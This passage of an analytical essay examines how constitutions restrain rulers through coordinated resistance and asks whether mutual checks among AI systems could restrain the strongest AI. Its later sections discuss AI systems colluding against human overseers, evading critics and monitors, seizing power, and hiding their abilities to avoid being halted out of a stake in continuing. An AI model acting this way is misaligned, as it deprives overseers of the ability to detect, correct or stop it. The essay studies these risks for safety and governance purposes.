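Repetition can change A's calculation. Suppose the groups agree that both will resist if the ruler robs either. If either fails to resist, the agreement collapses, and the ruler robs both in every later round without resistance. If A stands by, it gains 1 now but loses 6 in every later round. Let δ be the weight that A gives to the next round relative to the present one. Resisting is then worth 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) to A, and standing by is worth 8 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Resisting is better whenever δ exceeds 1/7, so even quite a short-sighted group will keep the agreement. A ruler who expects this leaves both groups alone, because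 the ruler gets 2 by doing so and nothing if both resist.

The agreement is self-enforcing but fragile, because it depends on A expecting to become a victim if it breaks down. If A is sure that the ruler will only ever rob B, it has no selfish reason to help B. Suppose instead that A thinks it will be robbed in every later round with probability q, and otherwise left alone. With δ = 0.9, A will resist if q is above 1/54, or about 2%. The ruler can raise this threshold by sharing the loot. If he pays A 1 a round to cooperate, A resists only if q is above 11/63, or about 17%, and the ruler still keeps 4, twice what he earns by respecting everyone's rights.

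A written constitution can help by settling in advance what counts as a breach by the ruler. Without one, one group may see an emergency arrest as an outrage while the other sees it as sound policing, so neither can count on the other. Both groups must recognise when the ruler has exceeded a limit, and each must expect the other to recognise it too, even if they disagree about where the limit should be.

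Weingast applies the model to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced King James II with William and Mary. Charles II had attacked his Whig opponents, and most Tories did not oppose him. When his brother James attacked the Tories too, the two parties combined against him. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed the acts they would no longer tolerate, including levying taxes without Parliament's consent.

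The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have tested similar games in the laboratory with students playing for money. When the two responders could not communicate, leaders robbed neither of them in only 7% of cases. When responders could first tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on the form of communication. Purely selfish players should have ignored these messages, because the game was played only once and the messages were not binding. It seems that some people will give up money to resist a leader who robs someone else. Still, leaders robbed someone in well over half of cases. In a later experiment with repeated play, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a small group and found the same rates of robbery and resistance as among individuals. A few students deciding together are very different from a political party, but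 the result gives some reason to apply the model to collectives.

### Why the powerful go along

Rulers act through officials, who face a coordination problem of their own. An official who refuses an unlawful order alone will probably lose her job, but a ruler cannot easily dismiss everyone if they all refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* that well-known human rights laws can help officials predict one another's refusals. On this account, publicizing a law can restrain a government even if no court applies it. The threat of a change of government also restrains rulers. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018) argue in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* that officials have less reason to carry out unlawful acts if they expect the next government to obey the law and not to uphold those acts.

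In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) argues that a ruler may even want to be easier to overthrow. Successful leaders are tempted to cheat the people who helped them win, and supporters who foresee this will not take risks for a leader. If he brings them together in a court or council, they can learn that he has cheated one of them and jointly abandon him. This check makes him stronger, because it helps him recruit the supporters he needs to defeat his rivals. But it protects only those supporters, who may help him rob everyone else.

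Levinson gives a broader account of why the powerful accept legal limits. His book *Law for Leviathan* (2024) treats constitutional and international law as one project of making the state the subject of law instead of its source. His article *Parchment and Politics* (2011) asks why officials don't simply discard constitutional rules that get in their way. One reason he gives is coordination, as in Hardin and Weingast. Another is reciprocity, since a party that respects its opponents' rights this year may need the same protection after the next election. Institutions also attract defenders. Small American states would lose a great deal if a chamber based on population replaced the Senate, so they protect it, and politicians build careers around its procedures.

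This account explains the stability of institutions better than the protection of unpopular people. Small states have senators to defend them, but a foreign prisoner has few allies, and the majority rarely expects to be in his position. Levinson's *Making Government Pay* (2000) argues that courts cannot assume damages deter a government as they deter a firm, because taxpayers provide the money and officials respond to votes. The rules therefore bind a government mostly through the political consequences of breaking them, which vary with the victim.

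### English borrowing after 1688

In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast used public credit to test whether the settlement after 1688 bound the Crown. Kings had long forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid them late. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of his debts, mostly owed to London goldsmith-bankers. A king who can default at will must pay high interest, if anyone lends to him at all.

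After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax, and many of the people who lent to the government sat in Parliament or had friends there. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid up to 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s and about 3% by the late 1730s. According to PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, the lesson is that a rule works differently when the sovereign cannot readily revise it. North and Weingast concluded that limiting the Crown had made its promises believable, which gave it far more money for its wars with France. A government can therefore become more capable by giving up the power to break its promises.

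Later research has weakened this evidence. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the revolution and moved with wars and political instability. If lenders had believed that the constitution solved the problem, rates should have fallen sooner. David Stasavage offers a narrower explanation in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003). Many government creditors were Whigs, and borrowing became cheaper when Whigs controlled Parliament and more expensive when Tories did.

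Stasavage's findings suggest that lenders trusted their own party more than the constitutional rules, though Parliament clearly mattered and the growth in lending remains impressive. This fits Weingast's game fairly well, since a rule protects people who can punish a breach. Such a rule would have given less protection to the great majority of English people, who were outside Parliament altogether.

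### How long constitutions last and which rights matter

Most constitutions don't last long. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton give an average lifespan of about 19 years in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half will not last 20 years. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at 16 years. If the risk of failure were constant, it would be about 4% a year, and only about one democratic constitution in 75 would survive for a century.

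Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer if many groups take part in making them, if they are fairly easy to amend and if they go into detail. The finding about amendment counts against the simple view of self-binding, that the safest constitution is the one that is hardest to change, because people who can't amend a constitution may discard it. How long a constitution lasts is also a poor measure of how well it restrains the state, since a dictator can leave a good one in place for decades because he ignores it, and a democracy may replace a good one with a better one.

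Alberts and colleagues explain a constitution's survival by the incentives of anyone able to overthrow the system, including a government that has lost an election. Those incentives depend largely on how much the loser of an election stands to lose. Suppose ruling is worth 10 to a party, and a coup would succeed half the time, leave the party with nothing if it failed, and involve a loss of 3 either way. The coup is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. The party will accept defeat if it would keep property and freedom worth 4 to it in opposition, but it will fight if its opponents would take everything. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes a limit on what losers can have taken from them as one of Weingast's basic conditions for a stable constitution.

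A constitution can be self-enforcing among powerful groups without protecting the people they exploit. Mittal and Weingast judge in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013) that by about 1800 American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing except over slavery. For decades Congress reassured white Southerners by keeping slave states and free states equal in number, so that the South could block antislavery laws in the Senate. This kept the peace between the groups that could break it, but it also protected slavery. The enslaved numbered nearly four million by 1860 and had no vote.

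Written rights vary a good deal in their effects. *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, 2020) compared constitutional texts with governments' behaviour around the world and found little sign that adding a right to free speech or a ban on torture improved that behaviour. The rights to form unions, to form political parties and to practise a religion, which people exercise through organisations, were more effective.

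Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to the organisations. A journalist arrested for an article has to persuade strangers to take risks for her. A union already has members, money, lawyers and a way to call a strike, and a strong interest in defending the right that lets it exist. It can therefore solve much of the coordination problem before a breach occurs. The comparison can't entirely rule out that countries with strong unions are more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that some of the best checks on one powerful group agent are other group agents.

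### Leaders who escape their limits

Modern leaders usually weaken constitutional limits without openly abolishing them. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates governments around the world, counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy in its *Democracy Report 2025*. Of these, 27 were democracies when the decline began, and only nine of those remained democracies. Such leaders usually win an election, then put pressure on the press, the courts and the electoral authorities. Each step may be legal, or nearly so, which makes it hard for citizens to agree that their government has crossed a line.

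Presidential term limits are clearer than most constitutional limits, but leaders evade them too. Versteeg and several colleagues found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted terms after 2000 tried to stay in office. They nearly always used a legal route, such as an amendment or a ruling from friendly judges. Courts rarely stopped them, and most of the failed attempts met broad popular resistance.

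El Salvador followed this pattern. In 2021 the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges allowed President Nayib Bukele to seek a second consecutive term despite a constitutional ban. He won easily in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to let presidents run indefinitely. Many Salvadorans supported him because his crackdown on gangs had made their streets safer. The crackdown had also put more than 80,000 people in prison, many without a proper hearing. Voters who felt safe from arrest had little selfish reason to object, just as group A had none. The episode also raises a problem for the model, in which both groups want to keep the agreed line, because a majority may prefer to give it up.

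On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, and soldiers moved to seal off the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, staff piled furniture against the doors, and legislators climbed over fences. All 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including some from Yoon's party, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In its judgment, the court credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

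Yoon's breach was sudden and obvious, and it threatened legislators of every party. The next step was also clear to everyone, because South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Bukele moved in stages, with the support of a loyal legislature and most voters. This contrast is what Locke and Weingast would lead us to expect, though two cases prove little by themselves.

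### What the checks depend on

Citizens can punish a breach only if they notice it, so governments that intend to exceed their powers have reason to control information. Citizens also need a shared standard for when to punish a breach. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates. Only a small fraction would abandon their party's candidate for undermining democratic rules, even though all respondents could see the breach.

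People must also be able to act together, which Chinese censors seem to understand. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, 2013) found that censors left much harsh criticism of the government online and concentrated on deleting posts that might bring people onto the streets. A citizen cannot tell from criticism alone whether anyone will join her. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones, a difference they attribute partly to the larger numbers of people that nonviolent campaigns attract. Chenoweth has since found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell to about a third after 2010, perhaps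 because governments learned to divide and outlast them.

Numbers matter most when the state needs the help that people withdraw. English kings called parliaments largely because they needed taxes. In 1980 Polish strikers forced a communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent union that soon had about ten million members. The government crushed the union under martial law the following year, with soldiers and police who obeyed, but it could not run the economy without the workers' cooperation. By 1989 it was negotiating with Solidarity again, and Poland held partly free elections that June.

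Oil is a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. A state with enough oil revenue can pay its soldiers without taxing the population, and a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can keep the wells running. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), after following countries over long periods and finding that governments did not generally become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken over most of the profits that used to go to foreign oil companies. If they are right, oil weakens the checks on a state when the revenue goes directly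 to its ruler. The ruler would still depend on the people who guard the wells and the palace, unless machines could replace them.

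## The case that a society of AI systems could restrain its strongest members

A ruler with machines for guards would no longer have to worry that they might refuse his orders, unless someone had built them to be able to refuse. The American philosopher Peter Railton considered such machines in three lectures on AI in Oxford in May 2022. He thought that people using AI for bad or misguided purposes were a more serious threat at the time than the machines themselves, and he doubted that we want machines to be tools that anyone can use for any purpose.

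Railton compares AI systems with children. A child with no independence of mind isn't trustworthy, because she will pick up whatever is around her, but most three- and four-year-olds will already resist an adult who tells them to hurt someone. Railton wants AI systems to be "allies" in a similar sense, less than persons but more than tools. They must notice harm, unfairness and other morally relevant features of a situation and respond suitably, though they need not be conscious or feel guilt. They would have to learn to do this because, as Railton says in his abstract in the Uehiro Centre's *2022 Lectures*, we have no "ethical algorithm" that programmers could write in.

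Railton thinks that any AI system that can resist a bad order might also escape our control. But he argues that such systems are spreading anyway and that we are unlikely to be able to control them all from one centre. He therefore asks whether they could help restrain one another.

### Why narrow self-interest fails

In his third lecture, Railton imagines a driverless car trying to join a busy road. A gap opens, and the driver behind it may have slowed down to let the car in or may be about to close up. A chess program can beat anyone without a theory of its opponent's mind, because the board is small and the legal moves are few, but a driver constantly has to guess what other people want. Some experimental systems treat each nearby vehicle as a rational agent and infer its goals from its movements. In simulations, they merge better than systems that only calculate speeds and distances.

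Two cars whose paths cross often face something like a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In Railton's version each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. To complete the game, suppose that if one car pushes ahead and the other gives way, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0.

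| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A car that pursues only its own goals defects, because it gets 5 rather than 3 if the other car cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Two such cars produce 2 units between them when they could have produced 6. Repeating the game doesn't help if both know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

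Self-interest can support cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last, as it did between Weingast's two groups of citizens. With the payoffs in the table, a selfish car that would lose all future cooperation by defecting will cooperate if there is at least an even chance of another round each time. Railton therefore goes too far when he concludes that machines good at driving, or at any other task that depends on cooperation, will not be narrowly self-interested. His conclusion holds better for strangers who meet once, as most drivers do.

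### Hobbes's reasonable agent

Railton finds the missing motive in Hobbes, who is best known for the view that only an overwhelming power can keep the peace. Hobbes's first law of nature is that people should seek peace, and use the means of war only if they cannot get it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A therefore cooperates in the first round without any guarantee. Because A could lose by doing this, B has reason to take it as a sincere offer. B then cooperates in return, following another of Hobbes's laws, under which anyone who receives a free gift should make sure the giver does not regret it. If B defected at first, A should pardon B and try again, since Hobbes tells us to consider future good rather than past evil. Railton calls agents who behave like this "reasonable", as opposed to merely rational and self-interested.

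Cooperating first can be a good bet. Suppose A and B will meet eleven times and would otherwise defect throughout, which would give each of them 11 points. A decides to cooperate twice and to give up if B has not cooperated by the second round. If B never cooperates, A ends with 9 points. If B defects once and then both cooperate to the end, A gets 30. The attempt is worth making if it has more than about a 10% chance of success.

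Hobbes was less hopeful, warning in *Leviathan* that whoever keeps an agreement first, when no power can force the other side to keep it, betrays himself to his enemy. Railton answers that cooperation has to come before the sovereign, because people create the sovereign's power by cooperating. He is right about where authority comes from, since a ruler has no police until some people agree to be police. But his argument doesn't show that a few reasonable agents could survive among many who would exploit them.

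Most of Railton's evidence that reasonable agents can flourish comes from human beings. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues gave people in small-scale societies around the world real money to divide with a stranger. Keeping it all was not typical in any of these societies, even when the stranger had no say. When the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, some people in nearly every society turned down low offers. In Vietnamese cities, drivers, motorcyclists and pedestrians cross busy junctions in a continuous flow without traffic lights because they trust one another to keep out of the way.

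Humans have many overlapping motives for cooperating, such as a wish to help strangers and a willingness to pay to punish unfairness. Railton compares this overlap to the redundancy engineers build into a safe machine, and he wants designers to reward AI systems for as many of these motives as possible, not only for completing the task. However, the experiments show only that people have such motives. They don't show whether training can give a machine the same motives, or whether those motives would last once the machine could do better without them.

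Reputation would support these motives. Passengers and drivers on ride-hailing apps already rate each other, and driverless cars could share such records much more widely. Every car would benefit from accurate ratings, so each would have reason to report any vehicle whose rating did not match its conduct. Railton admits that a single car might gain by faking its rating, and that the system would collapse if every car did.

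### A community as the first superintelligence

Railton expects the first superintelligence to be a community of people and AI systems, similar to the scientific community but much larger. Its members would share an interest in preventing any one system from becoming dominant, since that would threaten the community. If one system suddenly became far more capable than the others, it would still not be perfectly intelligent, and the community could draw on more varied resources and ways of thinking to resist it. The dominant system might split itself into many agents. Railton thinks these might work together harmoniously, but they would all descend from one model and so lack the community's diversity.

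His point about copies fits what happens in juries, where extra votes add little if the jurors make the same mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, similarly argue that we should expect deep breakthroughs from groups of AI agents that think differently rather than from a single superintelligent agent. But a group that is better at discovery may not be better in a conflict. Ten thousand copies might solve fewer hard problems than ten thousand different systems but still act faster, because they would spend less time persuading one another.

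Railton would prefer a community even to a dominant system with good intentions. If such a system had appeared in 1970 and used all its power to promote well-being as people then understood it, it would have shaped society according to mistaken views about homosexuality. Experts classed it as a mental disorder, and hardly anyone supported legal recognition for same-sex couples. People learned better because some gay people lived openly, without anyone's permission, and their neighbours gradually changed their minds. Approval rose even among white evangelicals, the least accepting of the American groups he compares.

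Railton doesn't expect the community to regulate itself. Just as governments license vehicles and drugs, he wants them to inspect AI producers, license AI systems and keep unlicensed ones off the internet. Inspectors would search a system's data for bias and check whether its goals were those of a reasonable agent in Hobbes's sense. Railton says people will game any value function, the formula that encodes such goals, so he hopes only for a critical mass of certified systems. Certification would probably be much harder than he suggests. An inspector can measure a car's exhaust, but a neural network's goals are not written down anywhere she could read them.

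Railton also admits that nothing can guarantee a dominant system will never emerge. He finds some comfort in the tendency of agents to preserve their goals, because a system that grew out of a reasonable agent might stay reasonable. Hobbes similarly hoped that some sovereign would read his book and see that arbitrary rule weakens a state. Sovereigns ignored him and went on plundering their countries. Railton thinks popular governments have done better, for example by abolishing slavery, but that they are also in danger.

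### What a machine has at stake

In *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener doubts that a social contract with machines would have its traditional meaning. In a traditional social contract, parties with interests seek mutually beneficial cooperation with others they can trust and hold accountable. Jeff McMahan and others in the audience objected that satisfying an interest makes someone better off, whereas AI systems have no well-being. Kiener adds that a computer that breaks down only frustrates his reliance on it, whereas a friend who doesn't turn up on moving day betrays his trust. He also says that AI systems are not accountable to us or to one another in any morally relevant sense, and Railton agrees.

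Railton bases his reply about interests on a comparison between machines and institutions. The head of a college and its whole board may personally want it to sell its oil shares but refuse because the sale would reduce the college's income. If someone sues, judges can decide whether the board acted in the college's interest, which is distinct from that of any board member, and nobody has to believe that the college is conscious. In the same sense, something is in a machine's interest if it advances the machine's goals. According to Kiener, Railton conceded that these interests differ from human ones but insisted that they are genuine.

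This reply is good enough for predicting behaviour, and restraining a machine requires little more, because a penalty can deter a machine that has goals whether or not it can suffer. The reply doesn't show that anyone could wrong a machine. List would say the same about the college, whose interests matter only because they serve people.

Accountability is a harder problem. A court can take a college's money and remove its officers, but an AI system usually owns nothing and can escape a bad reputation if its owner can relaunch it under a new name. Railton's scheme would therefore have to depend heavily on licensing, since a system that lost its licence could no longer pursue its goals in places that required one. The lack of real trust matters less because many checks need only reliance. For example, people can rely on a losing bidder to complain about a rigged auction without trusting it.

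### Competing systems as mutual checks

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a way to get trustworthy answers from untrusted AI systems. He develops the idea in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Some AI systems would compete to propose plans and others to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of rival AI advisers. Specialised agents would then carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitored the budget and milestones and reported to people. A deceptive plan would succeed only if every critic missed the deception or kept quiet about it.

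Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of spotting a deceptive plan. Ten critics who judge independently will catch it 97% of the time, but ten copies that always notice the same things will catch it only 30% of the time. If every critic has a veto and each independently makes the mistake of objecting to 5% of honest plans, at least one of the ten will veto about 40% of them, and people will have to sort out the false alarms.

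Drexler wants critics with different histories and opposed objectives, and only narrow channels of communication between the systems. Each system would treat each problem as a one-off and keep no memory of earlier ones. He lists free communication and repeated decisions with visible actions among the conditions that make collusion easier. But Railton's cars need those same conditions to build their reputations. Designers may therefore often have to choose between systems that can learn to cooperate and systems that cannot easily collude.

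Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, a book about cooperation between people and AI systems, applies mutual checks to a whole civilisation. Its chapter *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* takes the US Constitution as a model, because its framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about designing the best possible government, and divided power even though this slowed decisions. The chapter argues that AI systems pursuing different goals could also hold each other in check. Each would have reason to preserve the common rules that let it benefit from what the others do. A system that even seemed about to take over the world would also be in danger, since a rival with nuclear weapons might attack first.

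This argument assumes that each system has only a small share of the total power. Suppose the strongest system controls 20% of the world's computing power and 80 others control 1% each. If strength adds up, 21 of the others, just over a quarter, have to act together to outmatch it. If the strongest controls 60%, the rest cannot match it even together. Foresight Institute also acknowledges that human cooperation depends on our limited ability to hide our motives, and that machines may not have this limit.

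### Building agents with limits

Designers could deliberately keep every system small. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), recommend dividing large tasks among agents with restricted abilities, permissions and budgets. For example, an office assistant that can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders is a serious security risk, because a malicious page could trick it into sending the files out. If designers divide these powers among three agents and control what passes between them, no single agent can both read a file and send it.

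This approach divides the knowledge and authority needed to cause harm among different agents. One agent may know how to do something dangerous without having the authority to do it, and another may propose a plan that only a third can approve. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system usually gets less general ability from the same amount of computing, but they think the tradeoff is worthwhile. Firms and multicellular organisms show that limited parts can achieve a great deal together, but they don't show that the whole will be safe, as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* demonstrated.

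Hyland and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Many agents together may be harder to predict than one. Some work, such as open-ended research, may need a generalist. Above all, someone or something has to assign the tasks, and a coordinating agent that sees everything and commands every other agent would itself be the dominant system. They propose limiting the coordinators too, having several of them check one another, and referring dangerous decisions to people. Their position paper includes no experiments of its own, so the safety benefits are still largely a prediction. Developers who earn money from general-purpose systems also have little reason to adopt such limits unless their competitors have to as well.

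### Limiting a position

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, explains why AI systems might agree to restrain the strongest among them. It describes a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy or cruel, that share a limited supply of computing power. One gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more computing power, until it crowds the others out. It can foresee that this will eventually ruin the society, but it can make the others suffer the harm, so intelligence alone gives it no reason to stop. The others therefore need a rule that limits whoever comes out on top. They can all accept it because the rule "limits a position, not a person" and any of them might one day hold that position.

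Suppose life under the rule is worth 8 to each system. Without it, the winner gets 20 and every other system gets 2. If ten systems have equal chances of winning, each can expect 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 without the rule, so all ten will vote for it. But a system with more than a one-in-three chance of winning does better without the rule, so the argument works badly once one system has a clear lead. In a society of unequal ability, the weaker members would have to adopt the rule early or be strong enough together to impose it.

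A cap on computing power would not be enough either. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture* predicts that the leading system would look for an advantage elsewhere, such as in better data or influence over whoever writes the rules. It might also control what the others know and persuade them that they too are about to rise. The essay therefore recommends independent sources of information and a separate limit on each route to power. It also recommends that the basic rules be slow to change but never fixed permanently, and leaves open how strict they should be.

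### Kindness between equals and between levels

The researcher Rose Hadshar suggests that checks and balances serve to preserve something like kindness in the system as a whole, as well as to prevent concentrations of power. She distinguishes kindness between agents at the same level, such as two people or two states, from kindness between levels, as between a government and its citizens or a superintelligent AI and a human being. Kindness between equals requires rules and some way to enforce them, such as a police force or neighbours who shun a man who beats his wife. Kindness between levels requires mutual understanding and something that keeps the two sides' aims aligned, such as dependence on each other.

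AI might improve both representation and enforcement. Hadshar imagines AI delegates that tell a government far more about what each citizen wants than a vote can, and rules that AI systems verifiably follow without anyone policing them. She also notes that perfect enforcement would require much better rules than we have now. People could no longer protect themselves from a foolish law by quietly ignoring it.

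Most proposals for mutual checks concern agents that are roughly equal. Hobbes also started from equality, because he thought even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with help from others. Railton's cars cooperate because each can delay the other. A pedestrian can't delay a lorry in the same way, so if it stops for her, it must be because its designers made it care about her or because someone would punish it for driving on. A superintelligent system would depend on people only if it needed something they could withhold.

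## The case that the checks would not carry over to AI systems

Mutual checks among AI systems could fail people in two ways. The strongest system might escape the control of the others, or the systems might restrain one another well and still do little for people. The citizens of ancient Athens could vote to banish a politician who grew too powerful, but this did nothing for their slaves. Some arguments against relying on such checks concern only one of these dangers.

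### Equality of power

Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy" with others in the same danger. Nobody can safely ignore the rest, so everyone has a reason to accept common rules.

David Hume considered what would follow without this equality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us, and they would own only what we let them keep. He added that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians had tempted Europeans to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. If AI systems became as superior to us as we are to Hume's creatures,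 we would have to rely on their gentleness, and the example of the American Indians suggests that this would protect us poorly.

Hume may be wrong about what the strong owe the weak. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) defends John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. On this view, even the weakest person has claims on society because of these capacities. The paper uses the view to argue that an AI system could be a person without being conscious, but the view also implies that a powerful machine with a sense of justice would owe justice to us. Even if the machine had this obligation, we might have no way to make it comply.

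Hobbes's equality also depends on even a tyrant having only one body, which has to sleep. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that artificial persons could split into any number of identical copies and merge again. An assassin who destroyed one copy of such a system would achieve very little.

The remaining check is confederacy, in which weaker agents combine against a stronger one. Suppose one agent has strength 10, nine others have strength 2 each, and the side with the greater total prevails. Five of the weaker agents can only match the strong one, so six must join to outweigh it. All nine together have 18. But if the strong agent wins over two of them, each side has 14, and if it wins over three, it prevails by 16 to 12. It might win over three by offering them a share of what the other six own. If its own strength grows to 20, it prevails even against all nine.

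Adding up strengths leaves out much of what decides real conflicts. The example overstates the weaker agents' chances because they have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that nobody will stand aside, while the strong agent can act at once. In other ways it understates their chances. Their skills may be worth more in combination, they may be able to do enough damage to make winning not worthwhile for the strong agent, or one of them may know of a flaw in its defences. Small groups of hackers have broken into companies with far greater resources, a modern version of what Hobbes called secret machination.

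The bleakest predictions come from models that exclude such possibilities. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) adapts a model of a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything from any weaker one. An AI system that always gains from more resources ends up with all of them, as long as it is stronger than each person individually, even if it isn't stronger than everyone together. But the model assumes that using power consumes no resources and that the weak can't form coalitions. Weaker agents might be able to protect themselves if either assumption were dropped.

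*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) is more hopeful about unequal power. It calls it very plausible that Hobbes's account of equal, self-interested individuals applies to AI agents, and it expects them to cooperate better if a far more powerful agent can dominate or reward them, as Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do. Such an agent could stop AI systems from fighting one another, but nobody could check it, and people would benefit only if it wanted them to.

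The most serious objection to this argument is that existing checks do not require equal power. A modern government can defeat any single citizen, yet a constitution can restrain it if enough people recognise a breach and act together, because the government's strength comes largely from their work and obedience. A large gap in ability would therefore matter much less if the strongest AI system still needed other AI systems or humans.

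### Cooperation that leaves people out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks that people would gain nothing from a balance of power among machines. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals coexisting with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with one another but not with people, because they could reason about one another's code to work out which promises were binding, and people could not take part in such agreements.

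In one of his examples, one system designs tiny machines and another checks the designs for us. Unknown to us, the designer's goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits itself to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approves its design. The checker can verify this commitment, so it approves the design, and we see only the approval.

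In this scenario the systems restrain one another. None of the 20 can take everything, and each keeps its bargain because the others would notice a breach. People are in the position of consumers facing a cartel. Competition between sellers protects consumers, but once the sellers have agreed to fix prices, their ability to watch and punish one another holds the cartel together. Similarly, AI systems that are better at enforcing agreements with one another are also better at enforcing an agreement made at people's expense.

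However, cartels often collapse, and American and European authorities encourage this by offering immunity or lower penalties to the first member to confess. People could make a similar offer to AI systems, in addition to using Drexler's measures for keeping critics apart. Suppose one system proposes a deceptive plan that would give it and nine critics a payoff of 10 each. If people promise 15 to the first critic to expose the plan, each critic does better by informing than by going along, and has to worry that another will inform first.

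Rewarding informers works less well as the gains from the plan grow. If the ten systems would split 1,000 equally, the reward has to exceed each one's share of 100. If the plan would give them control of the whole economy, people have nothing comparable to offer, and the critics may doubt that we will be able to deliver a promised reward. Rewards therefore look promising for everyday tasks but weak against a final seizure of power.

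Yudkowsky's argument also depends on abilities that AI systems may not have for some time. An AI system may be no better than a human inspector at reading a neural network's goals, and systems that can't verify each other's promises would have trouble conspiring. He is describing systems that have overcome this problem. Much depends on whether people can first get enough useful work out of weaker systems, including work on checks that don't rely on AI systems distrusting one another.

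AI systems can also hide their abilities from people without any agreement among themselves. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a case in which people would halt a highly capable system if they knew how capable it was. Such a system benefits from appearing weaker as long as it loses less by hiding than it can expect to gain. If being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it and tests catch 60% of the systems that hide, it will hide whenever doing so loses it less than 40. Even a system that wants to help people would hide if it valued continuing. When highly capable systems are not too common, all of them hide, and the tests reveal nothing about ability. Mohseni proposes that the decision to halt a system should not depend only on its capability.

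### Copies of one model

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent, as the jury theorem requires them to be. The copies are also likely to fall for the same bribe or attack. Suppose the nine weaker agents in the coalition example are three copies each of three models. The strong agent then has to win over only one model to prevail by 16 to 12. If all nine are copies of one model, whatever wins over one of them may win over all nine.

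Whether copies of a model share aims depends on what the aims are about. Developers can give two copies opposite tasks, such as arguing opposite sides of a court case. Copies would also conflict if each aimed to make money for its own user. But if training has accidentally given the model an aim beyond its tasks, such as keeping that model in service, every copy has the same reason to protect the others.

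Mohseni analyzes what happens when the monitors of AI systems come from the population they monitor. Aligned variants care about people and leave them a share of the available resources, while misaligned variants keep everything. Variants spread in proportion to what they keep. Monitors detect some misaligned variants and take away part of their resources. A misaligned variant therefore spreads if its expected loss from monitoring is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up.

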